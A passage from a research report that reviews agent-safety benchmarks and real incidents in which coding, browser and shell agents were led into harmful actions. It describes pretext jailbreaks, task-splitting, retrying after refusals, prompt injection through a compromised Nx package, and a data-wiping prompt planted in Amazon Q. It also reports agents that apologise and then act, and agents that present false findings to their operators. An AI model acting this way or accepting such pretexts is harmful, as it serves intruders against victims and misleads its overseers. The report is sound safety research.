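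Retrying worked more dependably. Counting an attack as successful if any of five independent attempts worked raised the average success rate over eight combinations from 28% to 42%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on requests with a technique, the success rate rose from 24% to 70%, but the share of tasks on which the model called any tool rose only from 53% to 74%. Much of the gain must therefore have come from tasks that the agent had been willing to attempt but had failed. LITMUS averages its three runs instead of taking the best, so a persistent attacker would probably also do better than its figures suggest.

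Better tools raised the rates further. Luo and colleagues connected Cursor's editor, running Claude Sonnet 4, to HexStrike-AI, a collection of professional security-testing tools. The share of chains the agent completed on the first attempt rose by 54 percentage points. Much of this rise presumably came from greater capability, but the share on which the agent acted at all rose by 81 points, so the tools also made it less likely to refuse. The agent may take a ready-made testing kit as a sign that the user has permission to test.

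### An agent with the administrator's password

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested somewhat older models on a Linux machine. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 malicious tasks, such as turning off the firewall, adding a hidden user with full control, changing a revenue figure in a company document, wiping the system logs and launching a fork bomb. An agent succeeds if the machine's final state passes fixed checks within 15 steps.

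The following counts are for agents that worked through a terminal and made one attempt at each task.

| Model | Completed | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44 | 0 | 8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 42 | 1 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 16 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28 | 23 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27 | 19 | 6 |
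| GPT-5 | 22 | 29 | 1 |

The last column shows that the newest models rarely fail at harmful tasks they do not refuse. GPT-5 completed 22 of the 23 tasks it did not refuse, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 28 of 29, while Llama failed at more than a quarter. In the 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, failed commands prevented more damage than refusals did, but by 2025 refusal was almost the only thing that stopped the strongest models from doing harm.

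Tian and colleagues' results show no clear trend in risk between older and newer models that control a computer, although they conclude that newer models are riskier. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed three more of the 52 tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed four more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one attempt per task. However, GPT-5 completed eight fewer tasks than GPT-4o and refused almost twice as many.

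The setup favoured the attacker, because the system prompt gives the agent the administrator's password and permission to use it, and discourages it from declaring a task impossible. Tian and colleagues reasonably defend the password as typical of real use, since an agent without such rights could not install software or configure a machine. But the encouragement to keep trying resembles GAP's tool-encouraging prompt, which made most models more likely to make forbidden calls, so an agent with neutral instructions might have refused more often.

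To see how many malicious tasks went uncompleted because of refusals, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless versions with the same structure and difficulty. It refused none of these and completed 83%, compared with 60% of the malicious tasks, so even an agent that never refused would have failed about one task in six.

The interface also made a large difference. When agents had to use a mouse and read screenshots instead of working in a terminal, GPT-5's completion rate on the malicious tasks fell from 42% to 21%, and Llama's fell from 65% to 17%. Claude 4 Sonnet completed none, although it refused slightly fewer than it had in the terminal. The agents often opened the wrong program and got stuck. This protection disappears as models learn to use graphical interfaces, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already completed 88% of the tasks through one.

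### Malicious programs

An agent can also do harm by writing a program for someone to use elsewhere. JAWS-Bench, by Saha and colleagues, measures this kind of harm instead of damage to the agent's own machine. It tested models including GPT-4.1, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in OpenHands, an open-source framework for programming.

The attacker starts with an empty folder, one unfinished malicious file, or a multi-file project missing one function. The results for the first two are in the earlier sections.

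| What the attacker supplies | Complied | Harmful output | No syntax errors | Ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written prompt only | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| One unfinished file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| A project missing one function | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

The last column rises again in the third row because the project already contains everything else the program needs to start. GPT-4.1 complied with a third of the written prompts but with 97% of the unfinished projects, and the share that ended in a working malicious program rose from 19% to 44%. Saha and colleagues think that existing code makes the task look like ordinary completion. But an attacker who can supply a nearly finished malicious project also needs the agent least. The 27% for written prompts is more worrying because writing them requires no skill.

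Models varied widely around that average. With written prompts, o1 produced a working program in 10% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 42%. Prompts that avoided naming the attack also succeeded more often. GPT-4.1 produced something harmful for 15% of the prompts that used a term such as "flood attack" and for 49% of those that described the same effect in neutral words. For Qwen3-235B, the rate rose from 26% to 72%. The paper also reports a rise from 19% to 65% for o1, but this doesn't fit o1's overall rate of 23%. For each of the other models in the main results, the overall rate is about halfway between the rates for the two kinds of prompt.

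These prompts hardly count as jailbreaks in the usual sense. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious coding prompts, describes JAWS-Bench as the only one that combines agents with jailbreak wording, but Saha and colleagues write that their empty-folder attacks use no jailbreak strategy. The prompts come from RMCBench, an older test for chatbots, and are disguised only by leaving out the keyword.

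The results were similar outside OpenHands. With GPT-4.1, 32% of written prompts led to something harmful in OpenHands and 31% did in SWE-Agent, another programming framework. The rate was 28% in OpenAI's Codex, which used a different model.

A program that runs without error may still do no damage. The researchers restricted the agents' network access and checked that each program finished normally, so a worm could pass the check without spreading. Before the code ran, a language model judged whether it was harmful, and its judgments matched the researchers' on almost all of the 100 outputs they checked. The 27% therefore measures how often an attacker gets working code judged harmful, not how often that code changes a machine, which is what LITMUS measures.

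### What the developers report

AI companies run similar tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic divides its tests of malicious agent use into programming tasks, requests to Claude Code, and control of a computer.

Some published refusal rates, reported here second-hand, are much higher than those from universities. According to the news report *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious programming requests in one test but did worse in Claude Code. For malicious computer use, *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a Coder Legion blog post about Anthropic's safety results, lists refusal rates of 88.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 88.4% for Opus 4.5, 86.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for Haiku 4.5.

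The newer cards show a tradeoff between refusing malicious requests and helping with harmless ones. Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, the model in LITMUS, but also refuses more harmless ones. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, that model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those useful to attackers or defenders) more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. LITMUS's rates for Sonnet 4.6 are therefore out of date for Anthropic's current models, though not all of those models have become safer.

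Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also claims that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep the limits it has been given. This is compatible with the low refusal rate, because an agent that rarely deletes anything on its own initiative may still delete a folder when a user tells it to.

### Why the two sets of results differ

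The type of request probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested in both, refused 86% of requests in the computer-use test, according to Coder Legion. In Claude Code, it called a tool for only 3 of the 40 direct requests by Luo and colleagues, so it held back at a similar rate, more than 90%. When the requests described a technique, it acted on 53% of them. Accurate tests of the same model can therefore produce very different rates if one uses openly malicious requests and the other uses requests that resemble system administration.

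The line between malicious and legitimate requests matters for the same reason. Anthropic's 150 programming requests were all for things that its usage policy prohibits. LITMUS includes operations that are harmful only if the wrong person requests them, so a model that follows a developer's policy may rightly carry some of them out.

Agents also fail some harmful tasks without refusing them, so refusal and success rates don't always add up to 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 31% of CUAHarm's tasks, completed 60%, and failed the remaining 9% or so for other reasons. If an agent begins a task but stops halfway, a developer could count that as a refusal, while Luo and colleagues would count it as a bypass.

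Differences in frameworks and instructions add to the gap. Most of the academic rates come from OpenClaw, OpenHands or a simple loop written for the experiment, sometimes with instructions that push the agent to finish. Developers are more likely to test their models in their own products. The framework alone can change a model's rate by more than 20 percentage points, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex between OpenClaw and Hermes.

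Test results also depend on whether safeguards outside the model are running. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the product may block requests that the model accepted in the test. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 with safeguards that block most cybersecurity-related tasks. Academic researchers who use a commercial service may encounter some of the same safeguards without knowing it, and their results would then include blocks that were not the model's own refusals.

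Developers and benchmark researchers also choose their own test cases. A developer has a commercial interest in a high refusal rate and can train a model on requests like those in its tests. Researchers who build a benchmark tend to keep the tasks that work. Luo and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, confirmed that each task was feasible before including it. This is sensible for measuring refusals, but it makes the success rates higher than a clumsy attacker would achieve.

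### The rates side by side

Each row below gives one model's result in one setting. The tasks and the stages counted differ between rows, so an average across them would be meaningless. The last two rows are refusal rates, so higher numbers are safer.

| Source | Model | Framework | Request | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | OpenClaw | Plain | System changed | 71.5% |
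| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenClaw | Plain | System changed | 58.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | Hermes | Plain | System changed | 34.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | Plain | System changed | 40.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hermes | Red-team pretext | System changed | 0.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hermes | Skill file, test environment | System changed | 64.7% |
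| Luo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | With technique | Any tool call | 47.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | With technique | System changed | 21.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | With technique and competition pretext | System changed | 50.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agent SDK | With technique | System changed | 31.1% |
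| Tian and colleagues | GPT-5 | Simple terminal agent | Plain, with administrator's password | Task completed | 42.3% |
| Tian and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Simple terminal agent | Plain, with administrator's password | Task completed | 90.4% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | OpenHands | Written prompt for a malicious program | Harmful code ran without error | 19.4% |
| Saha and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenHands | Written prompt for a malicious program | Harmful code ran without error | 41.5% |
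| *Anthropic's new model* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's programming test | Prohibited programming requests | Refusal | 100% |
| Coder Legion | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's computer-use test | Malicious computer use | Refusal | 88.3% |

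## Why do agents do what the same model refuses in chat?

Most current models refuse openly harmful requests in conversation, yet agents built on the same models carry out many of them. Researchers have proposed several reasons. Safety training may consist mostly of conversations, so the model has had little training in refusing as an agent. The agent framework may rewrite the user's goal or put it in the system prompt, where it carries more weight. Working step by step may focus the model on the next action rather than the overall aim. The internal signal that normally leads to a refusal may also be weaker when the model selects an action than when it writes a reply.

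These reasons can all be true at once, and training on conversations might be why the signal weakens. Part of the gap may also come from the tests, if the chat and agent versions of a request differ in how harmful they are or in how researchers score them.

### The same models with a browser

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) is an early direct comparison of the same models in chat and as browser agents. Its test suite, BrowserART, has 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version and a browser version. In 47 tasks the agent has to write something harmful and send or post it, and in the other 53 it has to do something harmful on a website, such as trying to log in to someone else's account. The agents ran in OpenHands, mostly on imitation websites. An attack counted as successful if the model attempted the harm, even if the attempt failed.

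Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B changed least, attempting only 11% and 10% as agents. All of these models date from 2024, so the scores don't describe current models, but the differences between them show that browser access did not lead every model to attempt most of the tasks.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether long inputs or access to tools could explain the gap between chat and agents. Agents read long inputs, so the researchers put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the chat requests. Only Gemini 1.5 became more compliant. They then gave the models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, and the models stayed about as cautious as in chat. The researchers concluded that neither long text nor tools alone caused the gap. They hypothesized that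 safety training had covered chat and simple tool calls, but not agents that combine tools with long records of pages and actions.

### What refusal training carries over

BrowserART could not test that hypothesis because it did not change the models' training. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did so in *Before Retrieval Begins*, using small open models with a tool that fetches web pages. They trained the models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then counted how often the models still called the tool for such requests. Harmful calls became rarer but did not stop in the three combinations of model and training method that preserved ordinary tool use. Refusal training on text therefore partly carries over to the decision to act. However, the researchers ran each training only once, and fetching a page is a much milder act than deleting a folder.

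Before this extra training, 34% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal. Kumar and colleagues had seen the same thing in browser agents, which apologised and then clicked anyway. Similarly, some agents in LITMUS refused an operation they had already carried out. Kumar and colleagues suspect that refusal training sometimes rewarded the apology itself. If so, an apology does not necessarily mean that the model is about to stop.

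In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) split the move from chat to tools into stages. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm at each stage, varying only the accompanying instructions and tools. These are the refusal rates for four of the models.

| Model | Chat | Prompted as an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
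|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Prompting the model to behave as an agent made little difference to refusals. Refusals fell in all eight models once the relevant tools were visible, even though the instructions still asked for a written answer. This conflicts with the dummy-tool result from BrowserART. The BrowserART study tested mainly large commercial models, whose developers may have trained them to refuse harmful tool calls, so each result could hold for the models tested.

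The scoring method also changed at the point where refusals began to fall. An automated judge scored the answers in the first two conditions, and a program checked for calls to the relevant tools in the others. Some of those calls may have been harmless first steps. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that scoring and wording could explain part of the drop.

The models' internal information about harm carries over from chat to tool use. A measure of this information fitted only on chat inputs still ranked a harmful tool request above a harmless one in 76% to 91% of pairs, depending on the model. But at the same measured level of harm, the models refused less often with tools, as if the threshold for refusal were higher. Refusals with tools were also easier to break. For requests that Llama-3.1-70B refused in both settings, an automatic search for jailbreak text broke every tool refusal within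 40 steps and none of the chat refusals. The experiments cannot show which stage of training created the difference.

### Adding an agent's parts to a chatbot

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, started with GPT-4o as a chatbot and added the components of an OpenHands web agent. They took ten harmful requests from BrowserART, put the same jailbreak text in front of each, and ran each three times. The chatbot refused in all 30 runs. The full agent went ahead without refusing in 14 of 30 runs (46.7%).

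| Set-up | Refused outright | No refusal | Made a harmful plan | Completed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Chatbot with a list of possible actions | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Chatbot with the goal in the system prompt | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | – |
| The same, planning all actions at once | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | – |
| The same, choosing one action at a time | 73.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% | – |
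| Full agent, which also sees pages and its past actions | 53.3% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Full agent without rewriting of the goal | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Full agent on real websites | 10.0% | 66.7% | 30.0% | 3.3% |

(On real websites, the agent refused but acted anyway in the remaining 23.3% of runs. A dash means that the set-up had no browser to act with.)

The list of actions had no effect until the goal was also in the system prompt. Chiang and colleagues suggest that safety training did not prepare the model for a user's request there. Another reason is that models give priority to system messages, so a framework that copies the user's words into one may give a malicious user some of the operator's authority.

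Turning off goal rewriting raised outright refusals by 13 points but didn't change the share of harmful plans or completed harms, so the rewriting is less worrying than it first appears. An example in the paper suggests why. When the user asked for an email persuading someone to reveal a social security number, the framework turned this into a request to visit the email site and summarise it. An agent that accepts the new goal hasn't refused, but it isn't doing what the attacker wanted. The 46.7% therefore overstates the harm, which the agent completed in 33.3% of runs.

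Refusal rates were an even poorer guide to harm on real websites. The agent refused outright in only three of 30 runs but completed the harmful task in just one, because the pages were harder to operate.

The sample is too small to rank the components. A 20-point step is only six runs, and repeated runs of the same request tend to go the same way, so even the largest steps between chatbot and agent could be partly chance. Kumar and colleagues ran all 100 tasks with the same version of GPT-4o and the same framework. Their agent attempted 74% of the tasks without any jailbreak, and 94% after they added a similar prefix to the ones it had refused. The results for ten requests were evidently very different from those for a hundred, although the two research groups also judged harm differently. The difference between 0 and 14 runs is still large enough to show that something about the agent mattered.

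The evidence that agents lose track of the overall aim is also thin. In Chiang and colleagues' test, choosing one action at a time led to only three more runs without a refusal than planning everything at once. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) adds some support from models that use tools to examine images. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer partly restored refusals, which fits the idea that a request has less influence as tool results accumulate after it. That idea may also explain why the Wikipedia page in BrowserART had so little effect, since the page came before the request and the request was still the last thing in the model's input.

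### 2,304 prompts in chat and with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues ran a larger comparison and also looked for a cause inside the model. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. The prompts come in groups of three with the same intent. One is an ordinary chat message, one asks a model with tools to act, and one does the same with jailbreak-style pressure. Each of the five models tested received 384 harmful groups.

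The tools were functions for office tasks such as wiring money, changing a grade or retrieving a patient's record. The models wrote the calls, but no software ran them. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected data or left out a required approval. The main measure is how many of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

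| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command-R-7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The gap reached 66% for Qwen under pressure, but pressure widened it little for most models, and Gemma's gap shrank slightly. Model size did not predict the gap, as the largest model, Llama, had less than half of Qwen's. A system prompt with safety reminders narrowed the gap for every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

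This measure counts requests that a model refused in chat but acted on with tools, and leaves out those it accepted in chat but did not act on. Mistral, Gemma and Command-R failed to refuse 57%, 37% and 33% of the harmful requests in chat, but made unsafe calls for only 35%, 17% and 11%, so tools did not clearly make these three more compliant overall. The lower rates may not mean that the models were more careful with tools, because Command-R seldom used its tools even for harmless requests. Only Qwen was much more compliant overall with tools than in chat.

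### Restoring the refusal signal

As a model processes a prompt, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Gupta and colleagues averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless chat prompts, and treated the difference between the two averages as a direction. A prompt's refusal signal is how far its state lies along that direction just before the model starts to answer.

The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models and did not change significantly in Llama. In all five, a weaker signal was associated with unsafe calls. In a random pair of one unsafe run and one safe run, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

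That is only a correlation, so the researchers changed the signal directly. They took a harmful request with tools, set its signal to the value from the matching chat prompt, left the rest of the model's state unchanged, and let the model continue.

| Model | Unsafe calls reversed | Made a safe call instead | Made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command-R-7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
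| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

(Parts may not add up because of rounding.)

Because the researchers changed only this signal, the reversals are evidence that it affects whether a model acts, but they don't show that it controls how safely the model acts. Of the calls the models still made after the change, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal may suppress harmless calls as well as harmful ones. When the researchers strengthened it in a separate test until Mistral and Llama made almost no unsafe calls, the models also stopped making 87% to 90% of their harmless ones. The researchers reset the signal only on harmful requests, so nobody knows how many harmless calls resetting it would have stopped.

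The experiment also does not prove that tools weakened the signal, because the tool prompts used different words as well, usually naming the tool. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools shift a model's state no more along a harm direction than along random directions. The weaker signal might therefore be part of a general change that any very different prompt would cause.

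The calls that did not reverse are equally hard to interpret. They could have another cause, or refusal may also depend on other directions or layers that the researchers did not change. The direction may not even represent refusal. Removing a real refusal signal should have lowered refusals, but when the researchers removed this direction entirely, Qwen refused 94% of harmful chat requests, up from 78%, and Gemma's refusals also rose.

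### How much of the gap comes from the tests?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that models behave much less safely as agents than in chat. Gringras ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of agent framework, and analysed 60,112 results. Two of the frameworks, a ReAct loop and a pair of agents in which one criticises the other, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, a change Gringras had defined in advance as too small to matter. Some individual models' scores changed by more than the average.

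The third framework, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points. Much of that loss came from a flaw in the test, because the benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice questions and the splitting usually removed the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss.

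How a question was asked and scored often affected the results more than the framework did. Scores for the same question could differ by about 5 to 20 points between its multiple-choice and open-ended versions, which were also scored by different methods. Using keywords instead of a language model to identify refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Comparisons between chat and agents carry the same risk, because researchers usually judge a chatbot by its text and an agent by its actions.

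Gringras tested for bias, flattery, truthfulness and needless refusal, not for harmful actions. His ReAct agents had only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and they used none of these in about three quarters of runs. His results show that running a model in an agent loop changes its behavior little by itself. Rodríguez and colleagues found the same when they prompted models as agents without giving them tools. But Gringras's results don't show how a model behaves when a harmful action is available.

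Some agent tasks were also more harmful than their chat versions. In BrowserART, a chat request to write a blackmail message became a browser request to write one and send it to a given address. A model that weighed harm well should have refused the browser request more often, which makes GPT-4o's result look worse. Other differences exaggerate the gap between chat and agent results. A chatbot cannot click through a website, so some of its safe results may be due to inability rather than refusal. In Gupta and colleagues' test, a tool call can count as unsafe because an approval field is blank, and a chat reply has no such field.

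Rodríguez and colleagues came closest to comparing equally harmful requests, because they left the requests unchanged. All eight models they tested refused less when told to use tools, by 16 to 84 points. The way refusals were scored might explain the smallest drop, but it is unlikely to explain one of 84 points. In AgentHarm, however, Claude 3 Haiku did the opposite and refused more as an agent than in chat.

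### From browsers to shells

BrowserART and the component tests by Chiang and colleagues concern browsers. Nawal and colleagues used a tool that only reads web pages, Gupta and colleagues used office functions, and Rodríguez and colleagues used AgentHarm's simulated tools. None of these studies gave a model the same harmful system task in chat and in a working shell, so the size of the gap for shell commands is unknown.

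The explanation based on training probably applies to shell agents too, since they also act through tool calls and read long outputs. The effect of placing a user's goal in the system prompt may also apply, but only in frameworks that put it there.

Losing sight of the aim should matter less when a single command can do the harm. A browser agent may need a dozen ordinary clicks and entries to commit fraud, whereas one shell command can erase a project that it names in full. The problem could matter more in long maintenance jobs, where pages of logs follow the request. In Chiang and colleagues' last test, the difficulty of using real websites prevented most of the harm. That is little reassurance about shell agents, because they work with text, which most models in Tian and colleagues' tests handled better than screenshots.

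## Have such requests caused harm outside tests?

Yes, since 2025 criminals and spies have used such requests to get coding agents to break into organisations and steal their data. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose agents they used, and some comes from outside researchers who recovered an attacker's logs. In the clearest attempt at destruction, someone hid an instruction in an Amazon coding tool to wipe computers, but a programming mistake kept it from running.

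### Attackers who claimed to be testers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist whom the company code-named GTG-2002. The attacker used Claude Code and put a cover story in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions sent to the model with every request. According to the story, the user tested network security under official support contracts. The file also contained attack methods and rules for choosing targets.

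The attacker used the agent against other organisations' networks. The agent scanned thousands of VPN gateways, which let staff log in to a company network from outside. It collected passwords and copied patient records, bank details and social security numbers. It also studied the victims' finances to estimate how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The attacker threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it, and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

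Anthropic reports the theft as fact but is less firm about its extent, writing that the operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month. It doesn't name them or say whether anyone paid a ransom. It prints only simulated versions of the instruction file and the ransom notes. Withholding the originals is sensible because they could help imitators, but outsiders can't judge how persuasive the cover story was without them.

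Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a larger operation, GTG-1002, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic instead says they told Claude that it was the firm's employee. The attackers also split the work into small tasks, the strategy with the highest average success rate in AgentHazard. Their software gave these tasks to separate Claude agents, and each task looked legitimate by itself.

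The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the agent logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details, created an account to get back in later, and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. This took the agent two to six hours and the human operator five to twenty minutes. The theft violated confidentiality, and the extra account compromised the system's integrity.

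The agent reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. As in LITMUS, such false claims mean an agent's own account of an attack can't establish what damage was done.

Anthropic writes that AI did 80% to 90% of GTG-1002's tactical work, and bases this on the number, speed and pattern of requests. It does not show the calculation, so the figure is hard to check. The percentage also doesn't measure how difficult the work was, since a human may make one crucial decision about a target while the agent makes thousands of routine requests.

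The GTG-1002 report names no victims and lists no network addresses or other traces that defenders could look for in their own logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its advice that security teams adopt AI. Its announcement originally said the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

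### Cases from 2026

The best independent evidence comes from more than 1,000 agent sessions analysed by researchers at OALABS and reported in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The attacker made the mistake of copying Claude Code and Codex onto a server he had broken into, where the owner discovered them, downloaded his files and passed them on. The files included his prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' internal reasoning, so the researchers could trace his requests through to the commands.

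The attacker gave the agents vague orders, such as scouting a system, and usually overcame their reluctance by claiming to be doing authorised red-team exercises or security research. The agents found weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, and took data and credentials. The sessions document break-ins at 14 or more companies but don't confirm that he made money. The researchers concluded that the agents supplied much of the technical skill he seemed to lack. This supports the idea that jailbroken agents are useful to people who could not write the commands themselves.

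Across all the sessions, Claude issued nine policy blocks and Codex issued one. Most came when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data, which a real security tester would have no reason to ask. According to Help Net Security, he got around most of the blocks by rewording his requests.

The attacker's success seems to conflict with LITMUS, where a red-team pretext cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful actions to almost nothing. But LITMUS used a fixed template, whereas a real attacker can try a different story after each refusal. He may also have used other versions of Claude.

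The damage is less certain in an attack on the Mexican government reported in February 2026. Gambit Security found that a hacker had used Claude while pretending to hunt for bugs. SC Media reports that Claude objected when the hacker asked it to delete logs and command histories, but that the hacker overcame the objection by claiming to be doing authorised research. Claude eventually ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to the researchers cited in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

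Gambit counted nearly 195 million stolen taxpayer records, along with voter lists and civil registry files. It later put the number of affected government bodies at nine and attributed about 75% of the remotely executed commands to Claude, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports that Anthropic investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. A company representative acknowledged that the hacker had kept probing until a jailbreak worked, according to Claims Journal. However, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. These statements don't establish how much data the hacker took.

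Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes further thefts. One political activist, GTG-50029, gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. The activist also tampered with one victim's backups, so that restoring them would have let the activist back in. Unlike the GTG-1002 report, this one lists network addresses and domains for several attackers. It mostly covers what the attackers did with Claude and includes little about how they worded their requests, so it is better evidence of harm than of jailbreaking.

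### Instructions planted in software

An attacker can also send instructions to an agent whose owner wants nothing harmful. On 26 August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, were online for just over five hours, according to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025). When a developer installed one, a script checked the machine for AI tools. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* explains that the script then prompted such a tool to find and list files likely to contain secrets, such as access tokens and private keys.

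According to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025), the script also started the AI tools with a setting that bypassed their built-in protections. It could do this because it was already running under the developer's account, so the attack depended less on persuasion than the espionage campaign did.

The stolen data went to public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to the security company Snyk. BeyondMachines reports that researchers at Wiz, another security company, counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files. The theft is well established because the files were publicly visible, but the agents' contribution is not. Those totals cover everything the malware stole, and isotope13's *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack* describes the AI tools only as helping to find sensitive files. The malware also attacked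 availability by adding a shutdown command to the files that run when a user opens a shell, but it made that change itself rather than through the agents.

Anthropic reports that, in a 2026 case, a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, used prompt injection against an AI vendor's automated test environment and got an agent to reveal the vendor's keys for several AI services. The attacker used the stolen keys for further attacks, and a follow-up campaign tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic does not say how many of those attempts succeeded.

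The clearest attempt to make an agent destroy data came in July 2025, when an attacker added code to Amazon's Q Developer extension for the programming editor Visual Studio Code. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code called Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt to produce commands that would wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. The prompt described this as returning the system to a nearly new state.

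The attacker's change entered the code on 13 July, and Amazon released it four days later in version 1.84.0, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. On 23 July, the first notice from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, described only an attempted change that had affected no users. Two days later, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) acknowledged that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension. A syntax error had prevented the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems.

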